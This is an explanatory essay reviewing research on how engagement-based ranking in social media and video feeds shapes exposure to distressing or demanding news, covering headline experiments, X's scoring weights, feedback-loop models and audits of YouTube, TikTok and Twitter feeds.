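Outrage does attract people, at least when it concerns other groups. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* reanalyzed the Upworthy tests, looking at headlines that mention social groups. Negative language about a group readers didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative language about their own group. In an exploratory analysis, Robertson and colleagues also found that headlines scoring high on outrage got more clicks. They treated outrage as a blend of simpler emotions, and anger alone had no clear effect. But moral language on its own lowered clicks, so condemnation isn't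 a reliable way to attract readers.

The gap between 14.1% and 1.6% is about the closest the headline experiments come to testing self-implicating material. It suggests that people are less eager to read criticism of their own side. But the archive has no information about individual visitors, so nobody can check which groups they belonged to, and criticism of a reader's group needn't implicate the reader. A story attacking smokers' rights campaigners, for example, implicates a smoker less directly than a study of what second-hand smoke does to children. The experiments with hidden payoffs and calorie counts remain better evidence that people avoid information about their own conduct.

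*Negativity drives engagement on political TikTok* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Zicheng Cheng and Yanlin Li of more than 578,000 political TikTok videos from accounts with over 10,000 followers. Videos criticising the opposing party got the most likes, comments and shares. Videos criticising the account's own side also drew comments and shares, but few likes. People evidently do respond to some unflattering material. They may argue with it or share it in dismay, and comment counts don't distinguish viewers who took the criticism seriously from those who were furious at the person who made it.

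### Do likes and shares track attention?

Earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing, but neither increased clicks on Upworthy. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this could be because clicking is private, while sharing reveals something about a person to others. People may pass on an alarming story to warn their friends or to show which side they are on, and may choose what they read alone for different reasons.

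Negative news tends to get fewer reactions and comments on Facebook. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) analysed about 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions, such as likes, and 13% fewer comments than other posts, but there was no significant overall difference in shares.

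This doesn't contradict the Upworthy result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Upworthy tested different wordings for the same story, whereas Talaga and colleagues compared posts about different events and counted a post as negative if either the event or the language was negative. Their results can't show whether negativity caused the drop or how many people stopped to read. A user might study a photograph of a starving child for a minute but feel that pressing "like" would be wrong. Facebook also offers sad and angry reactions, but someone who is upset or unsure how to respond may not press any of them.

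Results on sharing vary with what researchers count. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* examined links shared from news sites to social media and found that people were more inclined to share negative articles, particularly political ones about their opponents, though the size of the effect depended on the news site and the platform. Talaga and colleagues instead counted how often users shared posts that news organisations had already put on Facebook.

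Comparing attention with engagement directly requires measuring both for the same people and the same posts. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, did this by building a copy of a social media site and running one study in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. Participants had two minutes to scroll through 100 or 120 political posts, half from the left and half from the right, in random order. The site showed only about the first 100 characters of each post. The researchers counted clicking "Read more" to see the rest as attention, and liking or sharing as engagement, a narrower definition than the platforms use.

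Participants placed themselves on a scale from left to right. In the four studies combined, for each standard deviation further to the right, the odds of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one were about 8% higher, and the odds of liking or sharing one were about 90% higher. In the American sample chosen to resemble the national population, the odds of liking or sharing were more than three times as high. People's politics were thus strongly related to what they endorsed but only weakly to what they opened.

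Someone who opens posts from both sides but likes only those from one side will look more partisan in a record of likes than in a record of reading. Many platforms can correct for this because they also record clicks and pauses. But researchers outside the companies can often see only public reactions, so they may conclude that people are ignoring views they actually read.

The gap could be smaller on a real platform. Barrie and colleagues warn that some posts may not have revealed their politics in the first 100 characters, whereas real feeds show names and pictures that make an author's side obvious. If participants couldn't tell that a post came from their opponents, they had no reason to avoid it. The site also didn't count anyone who read the visible part of a post and decided that was enough. And every post was political, so a participant who was tired of politics had nothing else to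 look at.

### What people are offered and what they open

Likes can understate how varied people's attention is, but recommendation lists can overstate it. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app by comparing users' stated interests, the articles recommended to them and the articles they opened. The app's internal records spanned six months and covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

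Users' stated interests predicted the category they clicked on most fairly well, but were a poor guide to their other clicks. For 77% of users, the most-clicked category was among their stated interests, compared with 62% when Park shuffled those interests between users. But the full set of categories a user had chosen overlapped only weakly with the three they clicked on most.

Clicks were also more concentrated than recommendations. The largest category made up 37% of recommended items and 69% of clicks. Part of that difference is due to sample size, since someone with hundreds of recommendations and six clicks will almost inevitably have clicked on fewer categories than the app recommended. Park therefore drew random samples from each user's recommendations, each with as many articles as that user had opened. Among the 251 users with enough data for the strictest comparison, the largest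 category's share was still about 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in recommendations.

A standard index of concentration, the sum of each category's squared share, was 0.082 higher for clicks. For scale, a reader who divides their clicks evenly between two categories scores 0.50, and one who divides them 70 to 30 scores 0.58. On another measure, of how evenly clicks spread across categories, the gap nearly disappeared for users with at least ten clicks. The narrowing is real but much smaller than it appears from the raw figures of 37% and 69%.

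This can't all be attributed to users rejecting what the recommender offered. Only 11% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's recommendation list, and about two-thirds of all clicks came through the app's headline sections. The records also don't show whether a user saw a recommended article, or read one after opening it.

Park's audit measured news categories, and Barrie and colleagues' study of a cloned social media site measured political ideology, so neither measured how difficult the material was. World news could include both the famine report and a royal wedding, and a post from the other political side may be disagreeable without being sad, demanding or unflattering to the reader. People probably also read more distressing material than they like or share, but to find out, researchers would have to label posts by how distressing they are and record who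 opens them.

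## How can ranking by engagement make hard material disappear from a feed?

A famine report can disappear from a user's feed without anyone at the platform deciding to hide it. This can happen when the software predicts that the user is more likely to engage with other material, ranks that material higher, and then learns from a feed that contains more and more of it.

### The scoring rule

Like X's feed, a ranker of this kind combines weighted predictions about each item into a single score. As a formula, that is roughly:

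score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

Each action this user might take, such as a like or a complaint, has a predicted probability between 0 and 1. The action's weight is positive if the company wants more of it and negative if the company wants to prevent it. For actions measured in amounts, such as seconds of viewing, a predicted amount replaces the probability.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's published code, lists some of the weights the code gives to user actions: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each second of viewing, and −234 for reporting the post. The code makes about sixty predictions per post, many more than the fifteen actions listed in X's May notes.

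JOPR points out that these weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so a popular claim based on them, that one report cancels 468 likes, is wrong. The large negative weight on reports still matters for distressing material. If the software estimates a one in 1,000 chance that a user will report a photograph of a starving child, the post loses 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.

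Even a post with a fairly high score can disappear. According to JOPR, X gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. A post that comes 200th out of 3,000 ranks above 93% of the candidates, but the user doesn't see it.

### What a quick skip does to the score

Most items lose most of their audience almost immediately. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a typical user of one of China's largest short-video platforms gets about 400 videos a day and watches only about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

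Suppose a simple platform gives a post 1 point when someone stays for at least 30 seconds and 10 points when someone shares it. Of every 100 people who see a famine report, 80 scroll past in the first two seconds. Of the other 20, 18 stay for 30 seconds and 2 share it. If the software predicts these rates correctly, the report scores 1 × 0.18 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.38.

A comedy clip loses only 20 of its 100 viewers in the first two seconds. Sixty people watch for 30 seconds and one shares it, so it scores 0.70 and ranks well above the report.

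Counting only people who got past the first two seconds would reverse the order, with the report scoring 1.90 and the clip about 0.88. Those people were eight times as likely to share the report as the clip. But the score is an average over everyone, and the 80 people who left the report count as zeros. If only 60 people had left at the start, and the rest had behaved the same way, the report would have scored 0.76 and beaten the clip.

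This example treats all users alike, whereas real rankers are designed to distinguish between them. If the software could identify the 20 people who would stay, it would rank the report highly for them and rarely show it to the other 80. But it would still miss readers whose records look like those of people who skip.

Counting viewing time can help a difficult report, because people can read it for two minutes without feeling that they should press "like". At X's published weights, 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty, although JOPR warns against treating this as an exchange rate. But counting viewing time also rewards posts that people can't help staring at. Twitter's earlier version of the formula appeared not to use such signals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this, arguing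 that such signals amplify trashy content that people would never share.

### How a small difference grows

The software also learns from the results of its predictions, which can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in what people see.

In a hypothetical feed, 30% of the items are hard and 70% are light. Users click on 4% of the hard items they see and 5% of the light ones. After each round, the platform gives each type a share of the next feed equal to its share of the clicks. Out of 1,000 items, the 300 hard ones get 12 clicks and the 700 light ones get 35. Hard items therefore get 12 of the 47 clicks, so their share of the next feed falls to about 26%. The table also shows what happens if users click on 6% of the hard items instead.

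| Round | Hard items' share if users click on 4% of them | Hard items' share if users click on 6% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| After 1 | 26% | 34% |
| After 5 | 12% | 52% |
| After 10 | 4% | 73% |

In the first case, the ratio of hard items to light ones shrinks by a fifth in every round. After ten rounds, users see hardly any hard items, even though they like them nearly as much as light ones throughout.

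The same loop can also fill a feed with unpleasant material if people engage with it more. On Upworthy, each extra negative word in a headline raised clicks by 2.3%. If grim items had that advantage, they would go from 30% of this imaginary feed to 35% in ten rounds and 81% in a hundred. This stretches the Upworthy result, which compared headlines for the same story, but it illustrates how an advantage too small for users to notice could change what they see.

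This result depends heavily on two of the assumptions, that tastes never change and that the platform never explores. Exploring means showing items that rank poorly in the platform's own data in order to find out more about them. Even a little exploration makes a big difference. If the platform allocates 90% of the feed by clicks and splits the remaining 10% evenly between hard and light items, the hard share in the 4% case falls only to 20% and stays there.

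Real platforms do explore, but their methods may not help the famine report. JOPR describes a rule that can lift one little-seen post to around the fifteenth place in a user's feed on X. To qualify, the post must have fewer than 1,000 views and its author must have fewer than 1,000 followers, which rules out most newspapers.

Dividing the feed in proportion to clicks is also a fairly mild rule. A platform that filled every slot with the type that got more clicks would remove hard items after a single round. Audits would be needed to tell whether real feeds follow either rule.

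### Position and popularity

Items lower down a feed get fewer clicks even if they are just as good. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) measured this by putting news articles in random order. American participants saw lists of ten articles from different outlets about the same event and chose one to read. The topics were climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. In the main experiment, with 204 participants, each article also showed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares.

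The article at the top got 17.8% of the clicks and the one at the bottom got 7.8%. Like counts mattered at least as much, since articles with the highest counts got 21% of clicks and those with the lowest got 7.2%. The articles' own merits can't explain either difference, because both the positions and the like counts were random. The effect of position varied by subject and was not statistically clear for climate change.

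Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, found a similar effect of position on Reddit, a discussion site. They showed 585 people screenshots of ten posts from its feed of popular posts and asked them to pick one to three to read. They rotated the posts to compare the same post in different positions. The odds that someone would pick a post were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the list than at the top. Participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices, and they didn't rate a post as less relevant, trustworthy or well made when it was lower down.

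In Chan and colleagues' experiment, the numbers of upvotes and comments had no significant effect. One likely reason is that every post came from a feed of popular posts, so all the numbers were fairly high. D'Ignazi and colleagues used counts that ranged from a handful to thousands, and widened the differences to make them obvious. Their participants were also choosing between ten accounts of the same event, so they had fewer other reasons to prefer one over another.

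Position in the feed strengthens the feedback loop described in the last section. In that example, hard items kept their 4% click rate however rare they became. If they also moved down the feed, their click rate would fall, and a platform that did not adjust for position would move them down further. Engineers can estimate the effect of position and correct for it. Like counts are harder to correct for, because a famine report that few people felt able to "like" really does have a low number beside it.

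In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind and tested it with people. Participants clicked on an article in a ranked list and could then highlight it, much like pressing "like". Each click added to the article's popularity, a highlight could add a bonus, and later participants saw the updated ranking. One version gave highlights a large bonus and based each participant's ranking mainly on the activity of people with similar politics. The other gave no bonus and used the same ranking for everyone.

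The first version led participants to choose more extreme articles and moved left-wing and right-wing readers further apart. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so the articles they chose rose up the list, and more moderate people then clicked on them. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents an economic model with a similar loop, in which boosting likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

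D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues studied political content, but their rule for updating the ranking also suggests what could happen to distressing material. In the most extreme version they simulated, a click followed by a highlight counted 101 times as much as a click alone. Under that rule, 100 people could click on a famine report without highlighting anything and together have less influence on the next reader's list than one person who clicked on an angry column about who was to blame and highlighted a passage.

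### Longer visits that do less good

A platform might accept all this if more engagement meant users were better off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to work out when that is true. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

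The model divides a user into an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a planning self that decides whether to open the app and would like to leave at a sensible time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the planning self's preferences as what the user actually wants. That is a reasonable starting assumption for people who regret how long they spend scrolling, though the film-rental studies can't show whether it is correct.

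A visit has two stages. In the first, the planning self still wants more. Each item is worth v to the user on average and takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, the planning self still wants another with probability q, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average.

In the second stage, the planning self has had enough, but the user can't leave while the impulsive self wants more. Each item leads the user straight to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The second stage lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, which can be less than one because some users leave at once. Each of these items brings no benefit and leaves the user worse off by W.

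Adding the two stages together gives the expected benefit of a visit, E[S], and its expected length in items, E[T]:

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the user doesn't open the app, and both benefit and length are zero.

The table compares a feed of substantial material, a light feed, and a feed that is half of each. W is 1 and q is 0.8 throughout, so users of any of these feeds want five items on average. The substantial feed has more valuable items (v = 3) that rarely hook anyone (p = 0.2). Its benefit is 2/0.2 − 0.2/0.8, or 9.75. The light feed has less valuable items (v = 1.5) that are hard to stop watching (p = 0.6). In the model, mixing two kinds of content averages their values of v, p and q.

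| Feed | v | p | Benefit of a visit, E[S] | Items viewed, E[T] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 3 | 0.2 | 9.75 | 5.25 |
| Half and half | 2.25 | 0.4 | 5.58 | 5.67 |
| Light | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 6.50 |

A platform that can see only the length of visits will choose the light feed, which gives users about a tenth of the benefit. It could get there gradually by replacing a few items at a time in the substantial feed, with visits getting slightly longer in every test. This can happen even if the platform isn't greedy, since Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it wants its users to be as well off as possible and takes longer visits as a sign that they are.

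If the platform makes the light feed even more moreish, visits keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.71, where they last 7.5 items and the benefit is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

Visit length can be a misleading measure of benefit even when content isn't moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the longest visits and the most beneficial ones come from different content, then the content with longer visits must either be more moreish or hold the planning self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A very clear article on pension reform is at a disadvantage here, because a reader who has understood it can put the phone down.

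Engagement can also be a good guide. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, the content that keeps people longest is close to the best for them. A moderately moreish item may also be better than a dull one if people get more out of it. But the platform can't tell which situation it is in from the length of visits alone.

A platform might notice that something was wrong if it counted how many people came back as well as how long they stayed. A user whose alternatives were worth 1.3 per item instead of 1 would stop using the light feed in the table but keep using the substantial one. The platform could also ask users what they want and rank by the answers.

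Difficult material often hurts first and helps later, which the model leaves out. In the model, every item in the first stage is worth the same on average, and none hurts at first. A famine report may be miserable for its first minute, and a reader may be glad of it only the next day. We can roughly allow for this by assuming that people tire of the substantial feed sooner. If q for that feed falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a visit brings a benefit of 3.75 and lasts 2.25 items. The user still gains nearly four times as much as from the light feed but stays about a third as long, so the platform has an even stronger reason to choose the light one.

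The model also leaves out any benefit to other people, such as famine victims who receive a donation. Its feed doesn't adapt to the user during the visit, so it has no equivalent of the loop in which hard items shrank from 30% to 4%.

### Tastes that take time to develop

People sometimes need to see a lot of something before they like it. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto's business school describes a model of what happens when a platform stops promoting something before then. Knight uses the example of hip-hop, which took about two decades to become the best-selling music in America. An algorithm in 1978 that tested it on disco and funk fans would have found little interest and stopped promoting it.

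In Knight's model, enjoyment rises with familiarity and then falls as people get sick of a style. This makes engagement hard to interpret. People may ignore a song because it is bad or because they haven't heard enough like it yet.

Even a platform that understands how familiarity affects clicks can undervalue unfamiliar articles if its tests are too short. Suppose people click on an unfamiliar kind of article 3% of the time for the first five they see and 7% of the time after that, while they always click on familiar articles 5% of the time. Over 20 articles, the unfamiliar kind averages 6% and is the better choice. A platform that stops after five would correctly measure 3% but wrongly conclude that the familiar kind is better.

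A platform can also fail to realize that it is shaping the tastes it measures. It treats low engagement with an item as proof of low quality, stops showing it, and so never gets evidence to the contrary. Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform's predictions are excellent as long as it keeps recommending in the same way. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, an account of the journal paper, that such a platform eventually stops exploring.

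Knight found that a less accurate recommender can make people happier in the long run, because its mistakes show them unfamiliar material and give them a rest from their favourites. Too much randomness, however, produces bad recommendations. Dolan reports that the advantage of some randomness became clearer when the model had three or more items to choose from.

The pension article fits this model fairly well, because someone who has read a few articles on pensions knows the vocabulary and will find the next one easier. The famine report fits less well. People may come to follow a famine closely, but few will come to like photographs of it, and seeing more of them could make some readers avoid the subject altogether.

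Knight's argument is also purely theoretical. The simulations contain no real listeners, and Dolan notes that an experiment would have to run for years to test the idea properly.

There is some evidence that people lean towards the familiar. In *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an experiment on how people choose articles, users in every group preferred articles that repeated what they had already seen and covered a narrower range. Algorithmic selection was associated with more interest in novel articles than social cues were, so replacing the algorithm with other people's recommendations wouldn't necessarily help.

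More accurate recommendations can also widen what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender shifted viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones and raised overall engagement. The paper's explanation is that a weak recommender falls back on what is popular with everyone, while a better one can infer individual tastes from limited data.

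This result and Knight's can both be true, although someone who had read Knight might expect the opposite. Better predictions can help a feed find people who already want to read about pensions, but they do less for people who would become interested only after the fifth article. The Netflix result is also about popularity, so the moderately popular titles that gained viewers may have been no more demanding than the hits.

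### The sleep reminder that kept people up

The same Chinese platform whose users skip most of their videos once recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these videos to a randomly chosen 10% of users by adding a small bonus to the videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. It removed the bonus for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

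Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the bonus ended, and their overall use was up by about 1% for six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the software had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. A system that rarely shows something gets few responses to it, so the software had little chance of detecting this by itself. The researchers call this an "inaction zone". The reminders forced the system to explore, and it used people's responses to the celebrities to recommend more of what they enjoyed.

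Two findings support this account. After the campaign, the feed gave more space to the kinds of video that celebrity fans had tended to get before it, such as games, anime and sport. Users didn't spend more time on live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, so they hadn't become fonder of the app as a whole.

Because users were assigned at random, the campaign very likely caused the increase, but how it did so is less certain. The changes in the feed were tiny. Celebrity entertainment went from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.06%, which seems a small change to cause a 15% rise in late-night use. Luo and colleagues argue that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, because users became more likely to watch its recommendations in nearly every category. But the same pattern would appear if users were in the mood to keep watching, and the researchers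 concede that they can't fully rule out a general effect of this kind. They also report that celebrity recommendations grew most for users who had previously received a moderate amount, as their theory predicts, though the differences between users who had received different amounts were too small to be statistically reliable.

In the campaign week, news made up a smaller share of the feed than in the comparison group. The share of recommendations was 1.1% lower for "civic news" and 1.8% lower for "current affairs and news". These are relative changes, so civic news went from about 4.85% of the feed to 4.79%. People still received slightly more news than before because they were using the app more. Civic news videos rose from about 16.6 a day to 16.8. Both the smaller share and the higher number persisted, on average, over the next eight weeks.

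Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use temporary boosts to discover interests that the ordinary ranking has missed. A platform could boost reports on a famine and might find interested readers it hadn't identified. But the system would also learn from everyone who scrolled past the reports.

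## What do audits of real feeds find?

The feed in which hard items shrank from 30% to 4% was hypothetical. Platforms are often reluctant to share data about real feeds, so researchers tend to test recommender systems from outside, in what they call algorithmic audits. They control or record what a user does and look at what the system shows in response. Some audits have found feeds that move people from politics to cheerful entertainment, and others have found feeds that amplify anger. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors compared feeds with different baselines and used accounts that behaved differently.

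### How to audit a feed

Some audits use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. A researcher could have one account watch reports on a famine and another skip them, and keep everything else the same. Any consistent difference in the recommendations that follow should then come from what the accounts watched. But the imitation is crude. Many sock puppets follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the first recommended video, so researchers can learn where recommendations lead but not whether real users would follow them.

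Donated data are browsing and viewing histories that real people give to researchers. These records can cover months of ordinary use, but the feed was adapting to the user throughout, so a long run of comedy clips could reflect the user's taste, the software's predictions or both. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) combined TikTok users' histories with bots to work out how the app balances familiar and new material.

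Researchers can also compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. This helps separate the effect of ranking from the user's choice of accounts, but earlier rankings can influence whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching back to a chronological feed. A chronological feed can therefore still show posts from accounts that people followed because of the ranked feed.

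### What would the user have watched anyway?

When a bot follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up watching extreme political videos, this is evidence against the recommender only if a similar person who ignored the recommendations would have watched something less extreme. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to make this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

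They started with the desktop browsing records of a representative panel of Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, about three-quarters of them from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right. For each history, four signed-in bots watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead, by playing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

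user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

On average, people chose more partisan videos than any of the three kinds of YouTube recommendation would have led them to. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels and small for people who watched mostly centrist channels.

YouTube may therefore have offered committed partisans more disagreeable material than they would have chosen. But the scores can't show that it replaced partisan news with more balanced news, because a bot that moved from far-right commentary to football highlights could also have looked more moderate.

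In a second experiment, bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar about 30 videos after the switch, whether the bots had first watched 30 or 120. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

This helps people who want to stop watching extreme videos. But if YouTube's recommendations change as quickly for other interests, someone who has followed a famine for weeks could lose most of the sidebar recommendations about it after watching comedy for a few evenings.

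### Two audits of YouTube

Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, audited Shorts, YouTube's feed of very short videos. They collected 2,124 clips about the South China Sea, where China and several of its neighbours have competing territorial claims, 281 about Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, and 2,137 on general subjects. Starting from each clip, a bot scrolled through 50 recommendations three times, watching each video for 3 seconds in one run, 15 seconds in another and up to 60 seconds in the third. The researchers then used GPT-4o, a language model, to label the videos' topic, emotional tone and relevance to the original subject, based on titles and transcripts. The audit covered 685,842 videos.

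The recommendations moved away from politics almost immediately. Their relevance to the starting topic fell close to zero at the first of 50 recommendations, whichever watch time the bots used, so it could fall little further. From then on, entertainment dominated the recommendations for bots that started with South China Sea videos, and it made up most of what followed the Taiwan videos. Joyful videos became more common and angry ones less common. Even in the general sample, politics fell from about 10% of videos to nearly none.

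The findings on emotion are less certain than those on topic, because GPT-4o chose the correct emotion only about 67% of the time in tests on two other datasets. The bots also gave YouTube very little information about their preferences. Each session began in a fresh browser without an account, and the bot watched every clip for the same length of time, so its viewing time showed no preference between, for example, a naval standoff and a dancing dog.

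Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, created 560 signed-in accounts and started them on news, fitness, gaming or randomly selected videos. At each step, accounts with an assigned preference received 20 "Up Next" recommendations and chose the one whose transcript best matched it. The preferences included angry language, grievance (sadness and discontent) and positive language. As a check, some accounts chose the transcript with the highest proportion of the letter "h". Control accounts chose at random.

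The table shows how much more of the preferred quality there was in the recommendations than in those given to the control accounts. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Starting video | Anger | Grievance | Positive language | Letter "h" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 138% | (60%) | 49% | (32%) |
| Fitness | 271% | 163% | 41% | (27%) |
| Gaming | 116% | 148% | (4%) | (25%) |
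| Random | 90% | (61%) | 46% | 20% |

Most of the extra anger in these figures seems to have come from the video that was playing, because angry videos lead to other angry videos, rather than from YouTube learning which accounts liked anger. Habib and Nithyanand also requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in, so YouTube could use the video that was playing but not the account's watch history. The recommendations for signed-in accounts were 6–9% less angry than these.

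A better test of what YouTube had learned was to compare the recommendations that each account got beside the same news, gaming and random videos. Beside the news videos, the anger-seeking accounts got recommendations 14% angrier than the control accounts did. The differences beside the gaming and random videos were about half as large and not statistically significant. For grievance, there was no significant difference beside any of the three types of video. YouTube therefore appears to have learned the accounts' preference for anger, at least around news, but this audit gives little reason to think that it learned a preference for grievance.

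### Format, topic or behaviour?

Both audits could be right about the same platform. Someone who shows no preference may get popular entertainment, while someone who always picks the angriest video gets more angry videos.

In a companion study, the team that audited Shorts tested how viewing behaviour affects recommendations. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared bots that watched every clip for 3 seconds with bots that watched for up to 60 seconds if the title was relevant to their topic. Over 50 recommendations, the second group's total relevance score was 97% higher for Russia in general and 151% higher for China in general, but only 24% higher for the war in Ukraine and 14% higher for the South China Sea.

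Behaviour therefore affects what Shorts recommends, but how much depends on the topic. Dagtas and colleagues conclude that the algorithm responds less to interest in detailed or complex topics. A simpler possibility is that YouTube has fewer clips about the South China Sea than about China as a whole, and so has less to recommend. Even bots simulating interest in broad topics got mostly marginally relevant videos, with average relevance rarely exceeding 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 2.

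The role of format is harder to assess, because neither team ran the same bots on Shorts and on ordinary YouTube. A viewer on ordinary YouTube can choose the angriest of 20 videos, whereas a Shorts viewer gets one clip at a time and can only watch it or move on. Habib and Nithyanand's control accounts are the nearest equivalent to the first set of Shorts bots, and the recommendations those accounts received did not, on average, become more positive over time. That hints at a difference between the formats, but most of the control accounts didn't start from news, and the two teams measured emotion differently.

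The bots' behaviour is the best supported of the three explanations. Topic also matters, at least within Shorts, but the effect of format is still unknown.

### Cooking instead of climate change

On TikTok, showing an interest in a serious subject wasn't always enough to keep it in the feed. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose which videos each of their accounts would engage with. The accounts played those videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. Each account ran for about an hour a day over 15 days in September 2025.

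In the most informative part of the audit, 32 accounts began by watching 25 videos on one of four subjects, with eight accounts for each. Half of the accounts for each subject took one side and half took the other. From then on, the accounts also watched and liked any cooking videos that TikTok recommended. The number of videos they encountered on their original subject varied enormously:

| Original subject | Videos encountered on that subject, all eight accounts |
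|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

For accounts that started with US politics, that topic settled at about 60–80% of the feed. Cooking became the main topic in the climate and vaccine accounts.

This resembles the imaginary feed in which hard items disappeared, except that these accounts liked both kinds of video equally, so their own clicks can't explain why they were shown more cooking. TikTok may simply have more cooking videos, or may have predicted from other people's behaviour that cooking would get more engagement. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity fully explains the result, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar levels of use. The platform's rules on sensitive subjects are another possible explanation, but a rule against climate denial alone wouldn't explain the result, because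 half of the climate accounts were looking for videos that called for action.

The results may not carry over fully to established users. The accounts were new, and they liked and bookmarked every video that matched their interests, which few people do. Up to about 80% of the videos in their feeds matched those interests. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites earlier research that found TikTok typically devotes only 30–50% of the feed to interests it has already identified.

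A platform can also treat both sides of an argument alike but treat subjects differently, so a user could see both parties' politicians every day and almost nothing about the climate. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked the reach of videos on three contested political topics and found no evidence that TikTok was suppressing either side to a moderate or large extent.

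### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter, now X, about posts from their own feeds in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed, using a browser extension that participants installed, and the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, judging which emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. They also judged each political post's leaning and whether it was hostile to the other side.

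Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Ranked posts also expressed more sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23). The increase in sadness was only about half the increase in anger, but it suggests that people did not simply pass over sad material, because ranking by engagement should then have made it rarer.

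The ranked feed made people feel more of every emotion the study measured. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. The researchers had expected the feed to make people feel better, since a platform needs its users to come back.

Political posts in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. These posts made readers feel worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

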